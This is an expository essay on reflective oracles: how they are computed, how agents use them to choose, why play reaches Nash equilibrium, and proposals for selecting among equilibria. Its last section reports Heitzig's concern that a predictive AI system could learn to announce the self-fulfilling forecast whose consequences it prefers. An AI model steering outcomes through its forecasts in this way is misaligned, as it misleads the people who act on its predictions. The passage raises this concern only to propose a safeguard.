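A table at level k has to pass a test that takes a finite amount of time. The program runs the machines in the first k queries for at most k steps each, using the table's entries as the oracle's answers. Because the entries are only approximate, it subtracts 1/2ᵏ from the probability of each answer and, with the leftover probability, stops the machine without an output. It also stops a machine without an output if the machine makes a query that is not yet in the table. This gives lower bounds on the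 probabilities of each machine's outputs. To pass the test, the entry for a query must be 1 if the lower bound for output 1 is greater than p, and 0 if the lower bound for output 0 is greater than 1 − p.

The tables form a tree. A table at level k + 1 extends one at level k if each old entry changes by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. The program starts with a table at level 1, looks for an extension that passes the test, then for an extension of that one, and so on. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries another branch.

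Suppose, for example, that the liar's query is first in the list and that the liar takes 20 steps to finish. Up to level 19, the liar has too few steps to produce an output, so the test doesn't restrict its entry. If the program always tries the largest entry first, it may assign the liar 1 at all these levels. At level 20, the liar finishes and almost always outputs 0, so the entry would have to be 0. But it can now move by only about one millionth, so no extension passes. The program has to go back to level 2, where it can lower the entry to 3/4. It can then choose 5/8 at level 3 and continue towards 1/2.

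The program never runs out of branches, because the existence theorem guarantees a reflective oracle, and rounding that oracle's answer probabilities to the nearest permitted values gives a table at every level that passes the test. The search therefore still depends on the fixed-point theorem to ensure that a branch remains, though it doesn't use the theorem to find an oracle. Each level has finitely many tables, so the program can return to it only finitely often, and the table at that level eventually stops changing.

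After that, each entry changes by smaller and smaller amounts and converges. The lower bounds also rise to the true output probabilities, because the machines run for longer and the margin shrinks. If a machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then from some level on its lower bound exceeds p and its entry is 1. The limit is therefore a reflective oracle.

Wyeth and colleagues correct Leike and colleagues' search by doubling the amount it subtracts from the answer probabilities. With the original amount, the lower bounds could fall from one level to the next. Wyeth and colleagues also extend the search to larger alphabets by adding tests that lead to a single cut-off for each output and make the cut-offs add up to 1.

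No computable bound exists on how long the entries take to settle. If one did, a program could run the search for that long and read off the answer to within 0.1, which is what the impossible program F would do.

### Strength relative to a halting oracle

A machine with a halting oracle can compute any limit-computable function to within a chosen error, such as 0.1. For each guess in the sequence that converges to the function's value, the machine writes a program that searches for a later guess more than 0.1 away and stops if it finds one. It then uses the halting oracle to check whether this program ever stops. Since the guesses converge, the machine eventually reaches one for which the program never stops, and that guess is within 0.1 of the right value. The machine can therefore compute the answer probabilities of a limit-computable reflective oracle to within any chosen error.

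Conversely, no single machine can decide halting with every reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues prove this by considering a limit-computable reflective oracle, O. If a machine could use O to decide halting, a second machine could use the halting answers to estimate how O answers a query about that second machine, and then do the opposite. This leads to the same contradiction as for D. The argument applies to every limit-computable reflective oracle, so these oracles are strictly weaker than a halting oracle, though no program can compute them.

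Other reflective oracles are much stronger. Wyeth and colleagues build them using the freedom to choose any completion for a machine that never stops. Suppose such a machine takes a number n as input. We can set its cut-off to 1 if the nth program in some list stops and to 0 if it doesn't, and extend these answers to a full reflective oracle. We can then find out whether the nth program stops with a single query at threshold 1/2. The same method can encode any infinite sequence of bits. There are more such sequences than programs, so some reflective oracles are not limit-computable. Eisenstat also notes that for any oracle, one can construct a reflective oracle at least as strong.

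The weakest reflective oracles are closely related to the consistent guessing problem, which Scott Aaronson named. The input is a program that returns true, returns false, or runs forever. If the program returns an answer, the guesser must give the same answer. If it runs forever, the guesser may give either answer. Every reflective oracle in the stronger sense, which also covers machines that may not halt, solves this problem with one query at threshold 1/2.

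Jessica Taylor proves in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* (2024) that no single method turns every consistent guesser into a halting oracle. For a given machine that consults a guesser, she writes axioms describing the machine's steps and the rules for guessing. The axioms imply that the machine stops exactly when it stops with every consistent guesser, so a search through all proofs eventually confirms each such case. If one method did turn every guesser into a halting oracle, the same search would confirm every case in which a machine with a halting oracle stops. A halting oracle could determine whether the search ever succeeds, so it could decide whether machines that consult it stop, which diagonalisation rules out.

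A consistent guesser is also enough to construct a reflective oracle, because it can steer the search through the tree of tables. If a branch ends, a program that explores it will eventually detect this. To choose between two branches, we apply the guesser to a program that explores both and outputs the other branch as soon as one ends. If both go on for ever, the program never stops, and either guess is safe. By comparing the possible extensions in pairs, the search can always choose a branch that goes on for ever, so it never has to go back. Consistent guessing is therefore the least power a reflective oracle can have.

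A reader's comment under Taylor's post adds that some reflective oracles are low, meaning that an ordinary halting oracle can decide whether programs that look up the reflective oracle's table will halt. A halting oracle cannot do this for programs that consult a halting oracle. The existence of low reflective oracles follows from the low basis theorem, a standard result about infinite paths through trees of this kind.

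## How does an agent use the oracle to choose, and why does play form a Nash equilibrium?

An agent with a reflective oracle can find the better of two actions with one query that compares their expected utilities, even if its world contains other agents that choose the same way. Fallenstein and colleagues design the agent to follow causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the action whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility.

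As in causal decision theory, this rule counts only an action's effects and ignores anything the action is merely evidence for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, but the first toss doesn't influence the second. An agent's action may likewise be evidence about something it doesn't affect, such as a prediction that somebody has already made.

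### Choosing with one query

A world program W simulates the agent's surroundings and returns an outcome, such as an amount of money. W may flip coins and consult the oracle. If the agent is unsure about the laws of physics or the state of the world, W first picks one of the agent's hypotheses with the probability the agent assigns to it, then simulates that hypothesis. The agent is a program A, which W runs as one of its parts.

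A second program, C, takes an action as input and returns the outcome that would result if the agent took it. For a robot inside a simulated universe, C could run the same simulation as W but replace the output signal of the robot's decision-making component with the given action. If the input is the action that A actually takes, C must return the same outcome as W, so W() = C(A()).

The agent's utilities lie between 0 and 1. We can rescale any finite list of utilities to fit this range without changing which action is best. For an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, we can then define a machine E that compares them. E runs C(1) and C(0) once each and looks up the utilities of the two outcomes. Their difference lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives a number between 0 and 1. E then flips a coin and outputs 1 with this probability:

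P(E outputs 1) = (u(C(1)) − u(C(0)) + 1) / 2

If the outcomes are random, the formula holds with expected utilities. The agent's whole program is one call to the oracle, A = O(E, 1/2), and the oracle's answer is the agent's action.

If action 1 has the higher expected utility, E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle must answer 1. If action 0 is better, the probability is below 1/2 and the oracle must answer 0. If the two are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, and either action is then a best one. Conversely, if A always returns a best action, the oracle meets the two conditions for this query.

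In the simplest example from Fallenstein and colleagues, the agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. Suppose each dollar has a utility of 0.01. E outputs 1 with probability (0.15 − 0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.475, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent gets $20. If action 1 paid $19.99 instead, the probability would be 0.49995, and the oracle would still answer 0 every time. An agent that estimated the probability from a few thousand runs of E would often pick the wrong action.

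Sampling would also bring back the infinite regress when the world contains other agents, because each agent would have to run the others. An agent that uses the oracle never runs E or C. It makes one call and stops, so any other agent's world program can safely include it.

### Death in Damascus

Unlike the $20 example, where one action is clearly better, Death in Damascus requires the oracle to randomise. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced this case in 1978. A man learns that Death has an appointment with him the next day. He can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in the city named in advance by a highly reliable prediction of where the man will be. Whichever city he decides on, he then has reason to think that Death will be there, and so has reason to choose the other.

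*Death in Damascus* is also the title of an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI research. The entry shows how an agent can lose money here if it follows causal decision theory and keeps its beliefs about Death fixed while it decides. The agent can buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if it survives, and it does so because it expects to survive in the city it chooses. Once it has chosen, it takes its choice as evidence that Death is in that city, decides that the ticket is worthless, and sells it back for one cent. The agent could instead update its beliefs after each provisional decision and stop at one it doesn't want to change. But whichever city it picks, it then wants to switch to the other.

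A reflective oracle provides a stable solution. Call the cities 0 and 1, and suppose that the agent has the following utilities:

| | Death is in city 0 | Death is in city 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to city 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Agent goes to city 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Death predicts the agent by running the agent's program once, and goes to the city that the program outputs. This run makes its own call to the oracle. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the agent's query. The agent and Death then each go to city 1 with probability q, independently.

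City 0 has expected utility 0.2(1 − q) + q = 0.2 + 0.8q, and city 1 has expected utility 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.8q. The second minus the first is 0.6 − 1.6q, so E outputs 1 with probability (1.6 − 1.6q)/2 = 0.8 − 0.8q. If q were less than 0.375, this probability would be above 1/2, and the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, making q equal to 1. If q were greater than 0.375, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, making q equal to 0. Both cases are contradictions, so q must be 0.375.

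Death finds the agent if both go to city 1 or both go to city 0, which happens with probability 0.375² + 0.625², or about 0.53. The agent's expected utility is 0.5 for either city. An agent that always went to city 0 would always meet Death there and get a utility of only 0.2.

The agent survives almost half the time because the two calls are independent. Death knows how likely the agent is to choose each city but cannot know the result of the agent's call. If a single answer determined where both of them went, they would always meet. Independent calls also make the $11 ticket worth buying, as long as the stakes are too small to change the odds much. The agent has a 0.375 chance of surviving in city 0 and a 0.625 chance in city 1. So even after the agent knows where it is going, the ticket is worth more than $4, and the agent has no reason to sell it for a cent.

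However, 0.375 is not the best value of q for the agent. If the agent could set q, knowing that Death's odds would change with its own, it would choose 0.4375 and get an expected utility of about 0.506. Causal decision theory doesn't lead to this value because it treats Death's odds as fixed when comparing the cities. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) argues that causal decision theory faces fatal counterexamples, and proposes a theory in which an agent considers which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome.

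### Comparison with self-ratification

Philosophers had already looked for decisions that remain best after the agent takes them as evidence. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) traces this idea to Richard Jeffrey, who called it ratifiability. Skyrms describes it as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions. James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discussed a version for causal decision theory in 1998. Fallenstein and colleagues explain that an action is self-ratifying if it has the best expected causal consequences under a world model that already includes the evidence that the agent takes it.

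Neither city passes this test if Death's prediction is accurate. If the agent learns that it will go to city 0, it concludes that Death is there, and it would get 0.8 instead of 0.2 by going to city 1. If it learns that it will go to city 1, it would get 1 instead of 0 by going to city 0. A mixed strategy can pass if Death predicts the odds rather than the final move, but only if the two cities have equal expected utilities when Death follows the same odds. This requires q to be 0.375. Self-ratification and the reflective oracle therefore lead to the same odds.

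A person who relies on self-ratification has to treat mixed strategies as options and find one that passes the test, whereas the oracle agent considers only the two cities and never compares odds. The oracle's table contains the odds, and an oracle with different odds for this query would not be reflective. Fallenstein and colleagues call the reflection conditions "global constraints" on players' mixed strategies, because a single table has to be right about every agent.

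In Death in Damascus, the agent gains nothing by switching cities after the oracle answers. The answer provides no information about the result of Death's separate call, so both cities still have an expected utility of 0.5. This addresses the objection to mixed strategies that a person who flips a coin can ignore the result, for example by staying in Damascus when the coin sends him to Aleppo.

Another objection applies to any theory that gives agents probabilities for their own actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi argues that an agent has no degrees of belief about what it will do while it is still deliberating. Joyce replies that causal decision theory doesn't need such probabilities, but that a deliberating agent may have them. In the oracle construction, C takes the agent's action as an input, so the agent can calculate an action's effects without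 a probability for taking it. But when Death copies the agent's program, a probability for Death's move is also a probability for the agent's move. The example shows that an agent's probabilities for its own actions can be accurate without contradicting its choice, though it doesn't settle whether human deliberators have such probabilities.

### More than two actions

An agent with more than two actions can compare them one pair at a time. It first uses the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1, and stores the choice. It then compares action 2 with the stored action, keeps the better one, and continues until it has considered every action. Each comparison uses a version of E that specifies the two actions. An agent with ten actions therefore needs nine queries.

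If we add an action that pays $25 to the earlier example, the first comparison again selects the $20 action. In the second comparison, E outputs 1 with probability (0.25 − 0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.525, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes the $25 action.

This method can also produce any mixed strategy over the best actions. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, equilibrium requires each player to choose each action with probability 1/3. The oracle can answer the first query, which compares rock and paper, with even odds, and then answer 1 with probability 1/3 when the agent compares scissors with the stored action. Scissors then has probability 1/3, and rock and paper each have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

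### Several agents in one world

The agent's program doesn't have to change when its world contains other agents of the same kind. Suppose there are n agents, each with two actions, and let F be a program that takes one action from each agent and returns an outcome. The world program W runs all the agents and gives their actions to F. Agent i's counterfactual program, Cᵢ, takes an action for agent i, runs the other agents' programs to get their actions, and gives them all to F. Agent i has its own utilities and comparison machine, Eᵢ, and its program is Aᵢ = O(Eᵢ, 1/2).

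These definitions are circular, because E₁ includes the program of agent 2, which refers to E₂, which includes the program of agent 1. Quining lets us write such programs. They also finish as long as F does, because when E₁ needs agent 2's action, it runs agent 2's program, which makes one oracle call and stops without running E₂.

F also defines a game in the classical sense. A player's payoff for each combination of actions is its expected utility from the outcome that F returns. Each player's mixed strategy is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to that player's query. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the players' queries.

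The expected utility of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of its actions' expected utilities, so any weight on an inferior action lowers it. A mixed strategy is therefore a best response exactly when it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest expected utility. When Cᵢ evaluates an action, the other players choose by calling the oracle, so they follow their actual strategies. The single-agent result then shows that player i's strategy is a best response exactly when the oracle meets the conditions for Eᵢ. If the oracle meets these conditions for every player, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

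The independence of oracle calls also matters here, because players in a Nash equilibrium randomise separately. The probability of a combination of moves is therefore the product of the individual probabilities. If players could share a single random answer, their moves might be correlated, and then the product would no longer give the right probability.

The theorem implies that any reflective oracle leads the agents to play a Nash equilibrium. We can represent any game with rational payoffs by letting F return the list of actions and using the rescaled payoffs as utilities. Since a reflective oracle exists, every such game has at least one Nash equilibrium.

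Second, for any equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. To construct this oracle, we set the answer probabilities for the players' queries equal to their equilibrium strategies. We can then use the existence theorem to extend these probabilities to a full reflective oracle, because the players' machines consult the oracle only about one another. If a game has several equilibria, which one the agents play therefore depends on the oracle.

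### Solving Matching Pennies

Let action 1 be heads and action 0 be tails, and give each player a utility of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Let m be the probability that the Matcher plays heads, and n the probability that the Mismatcher does. The Matcher expects utility n from heads and 1 − n from tails, so its comparison machine outputs 1 with probability (n − (1 − n) + 1)/2 = n. The Mismatcher expects 1 − m from heads and m from tails, so its machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − m.

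If n were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 to the Matcher's query, so m would be 1. The machine in the Mismatcher's query would then never output 1, so the oracle would have to answer 0 and n would be 0. If n were less than 1/2, m would be 0 and n would have to be 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so n is 1/2. The oracle therefore randomises on the Mismatcher's query, which it can do only if 1 − m equals the threshold of 1/2, so m is also 1/2.

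The even odds arise as they did for the liar, except that the loop involves two machines, one that copies the other player's move and one that does the opposite.

Each player's odds are those that make the other player indifferent, as changing the payoffs shows. Suppose the Matcher still gets 1 for matching on heads but only 0.5 for matching on tails. It now expects n from heads and 0.5(1 − n) from tails, which are equal when n is 1/3. So the Mismatcher now plays heads a third of the time, even though only the Matcher's payoffs changed. The Matcher still plays heads half the time, because those odds keep the Mismatcher indifferent.

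Utility maximisation alone therefore doesn't explain why a player uses particular odds. When the Mismatcher plays heads with probability 1/3, any odds are equally good for the Matcher. The Matcher uses even odds because the oracle answers its query with even odds, which the oracle must do for its answers about the Mismatcher to be correct. In classical game theory, too, the equilibrium condition determines the odds when a player is indifferent. The construction adds a mechanism that gives players those odds, but the mechanism is a table that already meets the condition.

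Not all games require randomisation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each comparison machine favours defection, so both agents defect. The proof-searching programs of Barasz and colleagues cooperate in this game because each bases its move on a proof about the other's move. A causal agent instead compares its own actions while holding the other player's strategy fixed.

### Are players no longer special?

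To a single agent, other players are an ordinary part of the environment, as Fallenstein and colleagues intended. The agent queries the oracle about a world program that doesn't label any of its parts as players. In the Damascus example, Death has no utilities and makes no choice of its own, but the agent uses the same method as it would against an opponent who wants to win.

This also lets an agent exploit weak opponents, which Binmore considered part of rational behaviour. If the Matcher faces a machine that plays heads with probability 0.6 whatever happens, its comparison machine outputs 1 with probability 0.6, so the oracle answers 1. The Matcher then plays heads every time and wins 60% of the games. It doesn't need to decide first whether its opponent is rational. If the opponent is an oracle agent instead, the same method leads to the equilibrium.

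The equilibrium theorem assumes, though, that every agent has the right model of the game and of the other agents' programs. If a Matcher is wrongly certain that its opponent always plays heads, it will play heads every time. A Mismatcher that knows the Matcher's program will then play tails and win every time. The oracle answers both agents' queries correctly, but the Matcher's query uses a false model of its opponent. Whether agents can learn enough about each other to avoid such mistakes is a separate problem.

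Another difficulty is that the modeller has to supply each agent's counterfactuals. The construction requires only that C agree with W about the action the agent actually takes, which may not be enough to determine C. In the $20 example, suppose that C wrongly gives $0 for action 0 but correctly gives $15 for action 1. E then outputs 1 with probability (0.15 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.575, so the agent takes action 1 and gets $15. C and W agree about this action, so the requirement is met. Since the agent never takes action 0, it never learns that action 0 would have paid $20.

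Causal decision theorists have proposed several ways to define what would follow from an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Robert Stalnaker's proposal to consider the nearest possible world in which the agent performs it. David Lewis instead used dependency hypotheses, which state in full how the things an agent cares about depend causally on its present actions, and which the agent weighs by their probability. C similarly picks a hypothesis at random and returns the action's outcome under it. But Lewis's hypotheses already contain the causal facts, and the oracle construction likewise assumes that someone has put them into C. The oracle can compare the outcomes C returns, but it cannot check whether C represents the right causal relations.

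To write C, the modeller also has to decide where the agent's action enters the world. This is difficult if the world runs the agent's program more than once. In Death in Damascus, C replaced the traveller's output and left Death's run of the program unchanged. If C replaced both, Death would always go to the same city as the agent, so city 0 would be worth 0.2 and city 1 would be worth 0. E would then output 1 with probability 0.4, and the agent would always go to city 0 and die there. This version of C also agrees with W about the action the agent takes. The modeller doesn't have to label other agents in the world program, but still has to mark which part the deciding agent controls.

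## Which answer does the oracle give when several are consistent?

More than one oracle satisfies the definition of a reflective oracle. The definition allows three answers to the truth-teller's query, and in a game with several Nash equilibria it allows the agents to play any of them.

### A coordination game

Two agents each choose action 0 or action 1. Each gets a utility of 1 if both choose 1, 0.5 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. Let q be the probability that the other agent chooses 1. Action 1 then has expected utility q, and action 0 has 0.5(1 − q). An agent's comparison machine outputs 1 with probability (q − 0.5(1 − q) + 1)/2 = 0.25 + 0.75q, which is above 1/2 if q is greater than 1/3 and below 1/2 if q is less than 1/3. This leaves three possibilities:

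| Probability that each agent chooses 1 | Probability that each comparison machine outputs 1 | Oracle's answer | Expected utility of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | always 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 1 with probability 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | always 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, both agents choose 1 with probability 1/9 and both choose 0 with probability 4/9, so each expects 1/9 + 0.5 × 4/9 = 1/3. Both would prefer either of the other rows. But each agent's action is a best response to the other's odds, so the oracle's answers are correct.

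The oracle's answers in such cases need not follow any principle. Suppose we write the same game a second time, adding to each program an instruction that does nothing. The new programs are different machines, with their own entries in the table. By the existence theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues, a single reflective oracle can settle on "both 1" for the first version and "both 0" for the second.

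### Two agents with different oracles

So far, both agents have consulted the same oracle. Suppose instead that agent A consults an oracle that gives the answer "both 1", while agent B consults one that gives "both 0". A chooses 1, B chooses 0, and both get nothing. Each oracle is right about the machines that consult it, but A's oracle describes a version of B that consults A's oracle, while the real B consults a different one.

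If each oracle must also be right about machines that consult the other, then neither oracle's answers can be checked without the other's, and the two together amount to a single shared oracle. If the agents instead had to pick their oracles separately, they would face the original problem again, since they do well only if they pick oracles that agree.

A game theorist might therefore object that the shared oracle assumes the coordination that a theory of games ought to explain. But the assumption is at least explicit. Wyeth and colleagues write that a reflective oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about one another. Classical game theory makes a similar assumption without stating it, since players need matching expectations to play an equilibrium. With an oracle, we can ask exactly what happens if the players don't share the same one.

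Whether the players need to share an oracle depends on the game. Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, so two players with different reflective oracles still each choose heads half the time. In the coordination game, the shared oracle alone coordinates the agents, and the theory predicts only that they will play one of three equilibria. The reply therefore shows that the assumption of a shared oracle is not hidden, but it doesn't explain how two agents could come to share one. Wyeth and colleagues study players who start out not knowing each other's strategies, but those players also share an oracle.

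### Removing unstable answers

One response is to rule out some of the consistent answers. In May 2015, Jessica Taylor and five other participants in a Stanford workshop tried to adapt trembling-hand perfection, a refinement from game theory, to reflective oracles. In the *MIRIx Stanford report*, they add a little noise to the oracle's answers, find a reflective oracle for the noisy programs, and let the noise shrink to zero, keeping only the oracles that are limits of this process.

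This refinement removes equilibria that depend on the other player never making a mistake. Suppose we change the coordination game so that both agents get nothing when both choose 0. "Both 0" is still an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner always chooses 0 gets nothing either way. But if the partner chooses 1 even once in a million games, action 1 is strictly better, so the refinement removes "both 0".

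In the original game it excludes no equilibrium. "Both 0" survives because a partner that chooses 1 once in a million games is still far below the threshold of 1/3, so 0 remains the best response. "Both 1" survives for the same reason. The mixed equilibrium survives because both players already use both actions, so small changes in their odds can offset a small amount of noise.

### Correlated oracles

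Another idea is to enlarge the set of consistent answers to make it convex. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles*, a post on the Alignment Forum, starts from the fact that the set of reflective oracles is not convex. For the truth-teller, answer probabilities of 0 and 1 are both consistent, but most of their averages are not. The same is true of the coordination game. Averaging "both 1" and "both 0" gives a table in which each agent chooses 1 with probability 1/2. Since 1/2 is greater than 1/3, a reflective oracle would have to answer 1 every time.

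Two drivers at a crossroads face a similar problem and solve it with a traffic light, which gives them correlated signals. Game theorists call the general solution a correlated equilibrium. A random device draws a combination of actions and shows each player only its own action, and no player can gain by choosing a different one. In the coordination game, the device could flip a coin and signal 1 to both agents on heads and 0 to both on tails. An agent that sees 1 knows that the other has seen 1 too, so it chooses 1. Each agent's expected payoff is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

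An ordinary reflective oracle answers each call independently, so it can't correlate the answers that different machines receive. The correlated version draws a table of definite answers at random, and every machine consults the same table. Machines query the oracle to find which of several options has the highest expected value. The distribution over tables is reflective if every option the oracle might name is a best option, conditional on the oracle having named it. In games, these distributions correspond exactly to correlated equilibria.

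The condition "given that the oracle has given it" is essential. The Stanford workshop had tried random tables without it, so each agent compared its actions against the overall distribution of the other's moves. With the coin flip, the other agent chooses 1 half the time, so action 1 appears to be worth 0.5 and action 0 only 0.25, and an agent told to choose 0 would choose 1 instead. The workshop arrived at a weaker notion, which it called a joint Nash equilibrium, and ran out of time before finding the right counterfactuals.

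The post proves that a reflective distribution exists for every game and that any weighted average of two reflective distributions is also reflective. This helps in studying what happens as a game's payoffs change. Suppose both agents get s if both choose 1, and 1 − s if both choose 0, and let s rise from −1 to 2. Only "both 0" is consistent at the start, and only "both 1" is consistent at the end. An ordinary oracle's answers must jump from one to the other. A correlated oracle can change gradually, by raising the probability of drawing "both 1" from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1. A follow-up, *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, proves more generally that the set of reflective distributions has a closed graph as a function of the game's parameters. Its author hopes this will let players reason about how their policies affect the equilibrium they end up in.

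These results cover only a finite set of machines that provably halt, and no query may depend on the distribution of its own answer. The second restriction excludes the liar, the truth-teller, and Death in Damascus as the last section set it up, where Death's destination depends on the traveller's own answer. The correlated version also does not choose among equilibria. It allows all the old ones and adds every mixture of them.

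### Cooperative oracles

A cooperative oracle, by contrast, is meant to select among the consistent outcomes. Garrabrant (2017) introduced the idea in *Cooperative Oracles*, a series of posts based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Each machine has a utility function, and we look for a reflective oracle whose outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other consistent outcome would make some agent better off without making another worse off. In the coordination game, only "both 1" qualifies.

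The oracle uses Pareto optimality only to choose between consistent answers, so this criterion makes no difference to best-responding agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only consistent outcome. Garrabrant considers agents that instead cooperate with the same probability as the other agent. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is then consistent, and a cooperative oracle selects 1.

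The second post of *Cooperative Oracles* turns this into a bargaining method. Each player specifies a fair set, made up of the outcomes where it doesn't consider itself exploited. Whatever the others do, the player must have some response that puts the outcome in its fair set, and these responses must meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. The theorem then guarantees at least one outcome in every player's fair set, and the method picks a Pareto-optimal one from among such outcomes.

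In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's utility is twice the probability that the other player cooperates, minus the probability that the player itself cooperates. Full cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. If each player objects only to getting less than the other, both must cooperate with the same probability, and the method selects full cooperation.

Suppose instead that each player thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, it lowers the most it will let the other have by 0.1 for each unit of its shortfall. When both receive u, each demands that u be at most 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u). The highest value that satisfies this is about 0.77, so despite their conflicting demands, each player still gets more than three quarters of what full cooperation would have given it.

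Pareto optimality doesn't always narrow the options to one outcome. If the second player always cooperates and the first player objects only to getting less than its opponent, the first player may cooperate with any probability. Raising that probability helps the second player and hurts the first, so all of these outcomes are Pareto optimal and the choice among them is arbitrary.

### Whose interests count?

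A larger difficulty is that an oracle has to work for all machines at once. For every machine with a utility function, there is another with the opposite one, so any change that helps the first hurts the second. Every outcome is then Pareto optimal, and the condition rules nothing out. The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma if we add a spectator who takes no action but wants the players' total utility to be as low as possible.

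Garrabrant's solution is to ignore spectators by looking at which players depend on which. The players in the Prisoner's Dilemma depend on each other but not on the spectator. The third post of *Cooperative Oracles* describes a procedure that finds a group of players who depend only on one another and selects a Pareto-optimal outcome for them. It then holds their behaviour fixed and repeats the process with the remaining players. The result is a stratified Pareto optimum, which always exists when there are finitely many players.

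With infinitely many players it may not. The post describes an endless line of players with no first member. Each outputs 1 with some probability and wants that probability to be high. Each player's probability must be half that of the player before it, unless the previous player's is 0, when it can be anything. The probabilities can't all be positive, because they would double with each step back along the line and eventually exceed 1. So either all of them are 0, or some player is the first with a positive probability. In both cases, a player with probability 0 could output 1 with certainty without affecting anyone it depends on, so there is always room for improvement.

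The paper therefore also accepts outcomes that are limits of stratified optima for each player. Such an outcome always exists, but in this example the weaker condition accepts the outcome in which every player's probability is 0, the worst possible result for all of them. The paper defends the condition by arguing that the players' programs respond continuously to one another, so a sensible notion of improvement should also be continuous.

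The method is fragile even with three players. A commenter on the third post imagined that the spectator must choose one of the two players to receive an extra utility of one ten-billionth. Everyone now depends on everyone else, so the spectator counts as a full participant, and mutual defection is again as acceptable as mutual cooperation. Garrabrant agreed and wrote that he and his colleagues had not found a way to deal with this.

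Another problem is showing that a good outcome in a game has an oracle that produces it. The equilibrium theorem already shows this for best-responding agents. For agents with other programs, *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* (2018) proves it only when each agent's strategy changes continuously with the others' strategies. Best responses don't always change continuously. In Matching Pennies, for example, the Matcher switches from tails to heads as soon as the other player's probability of heads passes 1/2.

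The post gives a counterexample showing that the oracle's freedom at the threshold can't replace this requirement. Player A flips a fair coin, and player B asks the oracle whether A outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If the answer is 0, B makes move 3. If it is 1, B asks again, and makes move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. The oracle may answer 1 with any probability x. If x is 1/2, moves 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and if x is 1, B always makes move 1. The average of these two strategies gives move 1 a probability of 0.625, which requires x to be about 0.79. But move 2 then has a probability of about 0.166 instead of 0.125. No oracle produces the average, so B's possible strategies don't form a convex set and Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply.

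Garrabrant stopped writing the series because a co-author was preparing a formal paper. When a reader later asked about that paper, he replied that he did not intend to return to the subject.

### Leaving the choice to the agents

If no oracle reliably selects good outcomes, the agents could look for them instead. In *Reflective oracles and superationality*, each agent uses the oracle to estimate both players' strategies. If it finds a small change that would benefit both, it shifts its own strategy slightly in that direction. A correct oracle can't predict an outcome that the agents would move away from, so only outcomes without such improvements are consistent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. But such an agent also cooperates with an opponent that always defects, because that outcome is Pareto optimal too. A second version avoids this by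 defecting when it expects to get less than it could guarantee for itself.

Our coordination game shows that agents who change their strategies in small steps can get stuck at the worse outcome. If both agents choose 1 with probability x, each expects a payoff of x² + 0.5(1 − x)². This falls from 0.5 at x = 0 to 1/3 at x = 1/3, then rises to 1 at x = 1. Two agents at "both 0" therefore stay there, because any small increase in x would lower their payoff. The post finds the same problem in the stag hunt, a similar game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. A hunter can escape this problem by accepting a loss at first, but then does badly against someone who always hunts hares.

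*Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure that doesn't rely on small steps. It divides the space of all mixed strategies into small cells, and the players eliminate cells in rounds, starting with those they like least, until one is left. This last cell is provably Pareto optimal if we judge each cell by its midpoint. A commenter pointed out that this comparison can mislead. The procedure might end at a cell that gives three players 2, 2 and 3, even though the midpoint of another gives them 100, 100 and 2.9999999. The third player's tiny loss prevents the second cell from counting as an improvement, but a point right next to its midpoint may give 100, 100 and 3. Making the cells smaller doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The author accepted the criticism and proposed the weaker goal of reaching an outcome that can't be improved by more than a small amount for every player at once.

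### Reporting a set of values

Heitzig (2026) takes a different approach in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. His oracle is a forecasting system whose answers people read and act on, so a forecast can influence the event it describes. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. If the oracle announces 0.1, investors stay away and the forecast is right. An announcement of 0.9 is also right, because it attracts money and effort. A forecast of 0.8 would be right too, though only precariously.

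Heitzig doesn't object to the influence, since people ask for forecasts to act on them. He worries that an AI system designed only to predict would still have to pick one of the three values, and could learn to pick the one whose consequences it prefers. He therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of values determined by a fixed rule.

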